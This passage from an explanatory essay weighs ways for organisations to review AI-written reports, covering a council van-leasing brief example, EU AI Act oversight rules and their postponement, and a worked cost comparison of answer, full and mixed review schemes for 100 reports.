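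The stakes are hard to judge before anyone has read the work. The van brief overstates the annual saving across 60 vans as £69,000 when the real figure is £3,000, yet it might look routine because its recommendation matches what neighbouring councils have done. Sorting work by the AI system's confidence, as in the DeepMind experiment, would also leave its high-confidence errors unreviewed.

Organisations can also make authors do more of the checking before an expert sees the work. The Conversation's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* recommends teaching employees to verify AI output before they circulate it, and reports that fewer than half have received any training or policy guidance on AI. An author who links to the right page of each source and lists the assumptions saves the reviewer from having to find them, and may notice problems before the reviewer does.

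This shifts some of the work to the author, who may lack the knowledge to do it. AI can also write a convincing list of sources and assumptions in seconds. If the council's fleet team asked the system for its assumptions and the list left out where the vans charge, the reviewer might check the list carefully and look no further. She still needs time to think about what is missing.

Finally, a reviewer can stop at the first serious fault and send the work back. This suits work that the organisation plans to reject anyway, but the author doesn't learn about the remaining faults. The van brief could come back three times, once for each flaw, and wait in the queue each time. If the reviewer is busy 90 per cent of the time, those waits could take more time than she saved by stopping early.

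### What the rules require

Laws and official guidance could limit how far an organisation can cut review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and intervene or override the system. They add that such frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do this at every decision.

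The requirement doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act also covers only certain uses of AI, which are unlikely to include preparing an internal brief about leasing vans.

US bank guidance doesn't set a minimum level of review for AI-written reports either, because the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative AI. For most of these reports, the organisation has to decide how much review is enough.

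### A budget for 100 reports

Suppose an organisation has 100 AI-written reports to check. It can use answer review for every report, full review for every report, or a mixed scheme. In the mixed scheme, experts fully review the 20 reports with the highest stakes and a random 8 of the other 80. The remaining 72 get answer review.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with one serious fault | 20 of 100, including 4 of the 20 high-stakes reports | Assumption |
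| Time for answer review | 15 minutes | Assumption |
| Time for full review | 109 minutes | GDPval's average; applying it to full review is an assumption |
| Pay for all reviewers | About $47 an hour | Implied by GDPval's $86 per review; applying it to all reviewers is an assumption |
| Faults caught by answer review | 20 per cent | Assumption |
| Faults caught by full review | 60 per cent | Assumption |
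| Repairing a fault | 2 hours | Assumption |
| Cost of an escaped fault | $5,000 in a high-stakes report, $300 in any other | Assumption |

The 60 per cent may be too high, since the teaching experts caught 44 per cent of planted errors and the programmers fixed 39 per cent of silent defects. The budget also leaves out false alarms, disputes and overheads, all of which would raise the cost of review.

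| | Answer review | Full review | Mixed scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of review | 25 | 182 | 69 |
| Cost of review | $1,200 | $8,600 | $3,300 |
| Cost of repairs | $400 | $1,100 | $600 |
| Escaped faults | 16 | 8 | About 14 |
| Escaped faults in high-stakes reports | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Cost of escaped faults | $19,800 | $9,900 | $11,600 |
| Total | $21,400 | $19,600 | $15,500 |

Answer review costs the least for review and repairs but the most in total, once the faults it misses are included. A manager who saw only the review and repair costs would choose it, especially if clients or other departments pay for the missed faults. The mixed scheme has the lowest total cost because it catches faults as well as full review does in the reports where they are most expensive, but it lets almost as many faults through overall as answer review.

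Which review scheme is cheapest depends on the assumed cost of an escaped fault. If every escaped fault cost $300, answer review would be cheapest, at about $6,400 compared with $8,000 for the mixed scheme and $12,100 for full review. If every one cost $5,000, full review would be cheapest, at about $49,700. Answer review and full review would cost the same at about $1,000 per escaped fault.

The mixed scheme also depends on sorting the reports correctly. If half of the high-stakes reports were swapped with ordinary ones, the scheme's total would rise to about $18,900, close to the cost of full review. The random sample of eight ordinary reports is too small to reveal faults reliably. One in five ordinary reports contains a serious fault, but there is about a 35 per cent chance that the experts would find none in the sample.

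Time may matter more than money. One expert reviewing 35 hours a week would need more than five weeks to review all 100 reports fully, but about two weeks under the mixed scheme. Even so, writing the reports by hand would take about 673 hours at GDPval's average, more than three times as long as reviewing them all fully and making the repairs.
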